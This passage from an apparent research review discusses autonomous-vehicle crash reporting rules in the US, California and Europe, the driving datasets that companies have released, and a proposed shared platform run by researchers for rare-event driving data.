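NHTSA publishes a further reduced version of the crash reports it collects under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The public spreadsheets list the company, vehicle, month, road type and what the car hit, and include a written narrative. Companies can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. They don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive,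 so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these files alone. Manufacturers whose cars send back little data may also never learn of some crashes.

California updated its own rules in April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) describes the update as the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Companies used to report disengagements, the moments when the automated system stopped driving. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, industry and other interested parties argued that this produced too many reports of routine events. The DMV now asks companies to report system failures that affect the driving task instead.

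According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the expanded reports also cover immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. Under California DMV's *Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting starts on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports are due on 30 September. Collision reports follow the federal order. The department can also demand information from a company about risky vehicle behaviour, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

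The hard-braking reports are the closest thing in these rules to a record of near misses. They will be difficult to interpret without video, because the 100-car study in Washington found that cars move in almost the same way in many near-crashes as in some harmless situations. A count of hard stops may show that a fleet is unusual, but not whether a car braked for a child or a plastic bag.

European rules add little crash data that researchers can use. Sandhaus and colleagues report that cars sold in Europe with higher levels of automation must carry an event data recorder, but that the recorder omits the location, time, path and context of a crash. Its data would also be available only by court order.

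### Reports and recordings

Suppose a robotaxi swerves around an opening car door and hits a cyclist. The public report might give the month, the type of road, what the car hit, and a few sentences about what happened. The company has the camera images, the lidar data, the car's route, and a record of how everyone moved. A whole-driving model can train only on the kind of data the company has.

Reports still have some use for research. Researchers have already used police reports to rebuild rough versions of crashes in simulation. A large set of narratives could also reveal kinds of event that nobody had thought to script. However, the narrative is one of the fields a company may ask NHTSA to withhold.

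NHTSA also uses the reports to look for defects, and it can order a company to fix its cars. Companies therefore have little incentive to volunteer evidence against themselves, which is a good reason to make reporting compulsory. A company that has met its legal duty may also be reluctant to add a video. Aviation's experience suggests that a separate channel that regulators do not use for punishment might collect more detail.

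### What companies have released by choice

Since 2021 several companies have gone well beyond these duties, though none has published a collection of its own crashes with full sensor data.

| Company | Main releases for whole driving | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,021 clips of rare events | City names, lidar data, object boxes, the ends of the test clips |
| Motional | nuPlan, then nuReasoning with 20,000 clips of unusual driving | The 1,000 test clips of nuReasoning |
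| NVIDIA | About 1,700 hours of mostly ordinary driving | Most labels, and the 80,000 hours used to train Alpamayo |

Waymo withholds the endings of the test clips so that nobody can train on the answers, which makes the benchmark more trustworthy. But the missing lidar data and bounding boxes limit how well researchers can rebuild the scenes in a simulator, and the missing city names make it harder to tell whether a model fails because an event is rare or because the streets are unfamiliar.

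Outsiders also can't check how rare Waymo's events are. The paper describing the dataset reports that the search and review kept 0.03% of the miles, while Waymo's challenge page gives the frequency of such events as less than 0.003% of daily driving. The two figures may measure different things, but outsiders would need the millions of miles that Waymo searched to find out.

Waymo and Motional both selected clips by the type or difficulty of the situation rather than by their own software's failures. This fits the interviewees' worry about revealing weak points, although neither company has said this was its reason. Motional's release is the best evidence that companies will share some valuable data, because it includes the object boxes, maps and written explanations that Waymo left out.

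NVIDIA, by contrast, sells chips and software to companies that develop self-driving cars, so public data can make its products more attractive. Its data licence fits this motive because it limits use to internal development with NVIDIA technology. Waymo offers its Open Dataset for non-commercial use, so the dataset suits a university better than a start-up that wants to train a product.

Wayve has published less of this kind of data than it asked others for. Its best-known public datasets are LingoQA, which pairs short driving clips with questions and answers, and WayveScenes101, a set of 101 scenes for testing methods that rebuild streets in 3D. Both are useful for particular research problems, but neither is a collection of rare events for whole driving or comes with a data curriculum. Wayve has the same commercial reasons as its rivals to keep such data private, and its example suggests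 that the 2021 request is hard to meet even for a company that agrees with it.

### A platform run by researchers

Researchers could also rely less on companies. In 2026 Yoo and colleagues, who counted more than 600 real-world driving datasets, proposed a shared platform on which many groups would collect, label and maintain data together. They argue that neglected datasets already contain scenes that current models handle badly.

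Their evidence consists of examples without error rates. They show mistakes that Alpamayo 1.5 made in northern Europe and India, some of which may have occurred because its images came from unfamiliar cameras. They also show that SAM 3, a general model that outlines objects in images, missed or wrongly outlined road surfaces in bad weather and emergency vehicles that look different from those in the standard datasets. A planner that relied on such a model might not give way to an ambulance that the model failed to recognise.

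Yoo and colleagues trace the neglect to four practical problems and propose a principle for each.

| Problem | Proposed principle |
|---|---|
| Researchers can't easily find a dataset with, say, night-time snow and lidar | Every dataset comes with searchable details of its place, sensors, weather, labels and licence |
| Many datasets are too small or have too few labels to be useful alone | One group can contribute recordings and another can label them |
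| Links break and software stops working when students leave or grants end | A lasting platform hosts the data, keeps old versions and accepts corrections |
| Each dataset has its own file format, coordinates and scoring rules | Datasets share common formats and tests |

The second principle would probably help most with rare events. A small laboratory might record three unusual crossings in a year, too few to publish as a dataset, but a shared collection could combine them with recordings from a hundred other groups. Yoo and colleagues also want failures found on existing data to guide what people record next. Mobileye does something similar internally by searching its customers' recordings for situations that its software handles badly.

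Pooling the 640 or so existing datasets would add less rare driving than one might expect from their number. If they averaged five hours each, about the length of nuScenes, they would contain 3,200 hours, of which about one hour would be rare driving at Waymo's estimate of 0.03%. The true figure could be higher, because some groups deliberately recorded fog, roadworks or chaotic traffic. However, many of the datasets lack the cameras or routes needed for research on whole driving. Pooling would mainly add variety in countries, weather and vehicles.

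123D, software that gives researchers one interface to many driving datasets, already implements part of the fourth principle. Schwarzkopf and colleagues cite it as an example of making existing data more useful without recording anything new. It saves more work as the number of datasets grows. Running 20 models on 10 datasets takes 200 converters if every pairing needs its own, but a common format reduces that to 30, one for each dataset and one for each model. But 123D can't supply images or routes that a dataset never had, and Yoo and colleagues note that it doesn't help people find neglected datasets or contribute to them.

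Schwarzkopf and colleagues recommend more generally that a laboratory first consider relabelling existing data, collecting data from other sources, combining datasets or generating new scenes, and record new driving only if none of these is enough. For rare events, a researcher might start by searching NVIDIA's public driving data, as OpenLongTail did to find rare clips for training. But only new recordings can add a real event that no existing dataset contains.

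### Running such a platform

Yoo and colleagues leave the hardest questions open, including who would be in charge of a shared platform. An institution with sole control would have conflicts of interest, and a platform without any central control is hard to sustain. If its funding ended, every dataset on it could disappear at once. They point to iNaturalist, a website with millions of plant and animal observations uploaded by volunteers, whose steering committee has members from several kinds of organisation.

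Licences limit what the platform could hold. Researchers can't combine data whose terms conflict, and NVIDIA's licence forbids passing its clips on, so the platform couldn't host them. It could at most list them and supply a converter for people who had agreed to NVIDIA's terms. iNaturalist avoids much of this trouble by making a standard non-commercial licence the default for contributors. The same approach would work for new recordings but wouldn't change the terms of old ones, and a non-commercial default might discourage the companies whose data would be most useful.

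Privacy may be a greater obstacle here than in the interviews. Yoo and colleagues warn that driving data can reveal where people live, their daily routines and identifying physical features, even without faces or number plates. A company can control who sees its recordings, but an open platform can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Rare events increase the privacy risk, because a local news story may identify people in a crash even if their faces are blurred in the recording. Blurring also removes information that a driver uses, such as whether a pedestrian has looked at the car.

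Contributors also need a reason to take part. Universities mostly reward publications, so someone who spends a year correcting labels or repairing software gets little credit. Yoo and colleagues suggest showing download counts, recorded uses and ratings, as GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face do. They acknowledge that this may not be enough and that conferences and employers would also have to value the work.

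A scientific precedent for these proposals is the Event Horizon Telescope, for which nearly 140 institutions in 19 countries agreed on data formats and methods to produce the first image of a black hole. It shows that laboratories can coordinate on a large scale, but the institutions shared one goal and needed each other's telescopes to reach it. A driving laboratory can publish a paper using nuScenes alone, so it has less reason to accept someone else's format.

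### Objections to the platform

One objection is that companies will release enough data on their own, as Waymo and NVIDIA have begun to do. Yoo and colleagues answer that companies go where there is business. As of May 2026, Waymo served 11 US metropolitan areas, while the world has more than 12,000 cities, and a robotaxi company has little reason to record rural South-East Asia. This answer is convincing for geographic coverage but weaker for rare events in cities where fleets already operate, because no group of universities could match the millions of miles that Waymo searched to find its clips.

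Some might object that researchers need only better standards and documentation. Yoo and colleagues agree that standards are necessary but doubt that separate groups will keep to them without shared tools and hosting. 123D partly supports the objection, since it put different datasets behind one interface without a new institution. It would be cheaper to extend 123D and add a searchable catalogue first, then see whether researchers use the neglected data.

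Researchers may also ignore most datasets because the data are poor. The proposed remedy combines users' ratings with technical checks. Ratings and download counts alone could reproduce the present imbalance, because well-known datasets would collect the most of both. A better measure for rare-event data would be whether adding a dataset to a model's training improves the model's driving on a separate test. Yoo and colleagues have not run that experiment on the neglected datasets.
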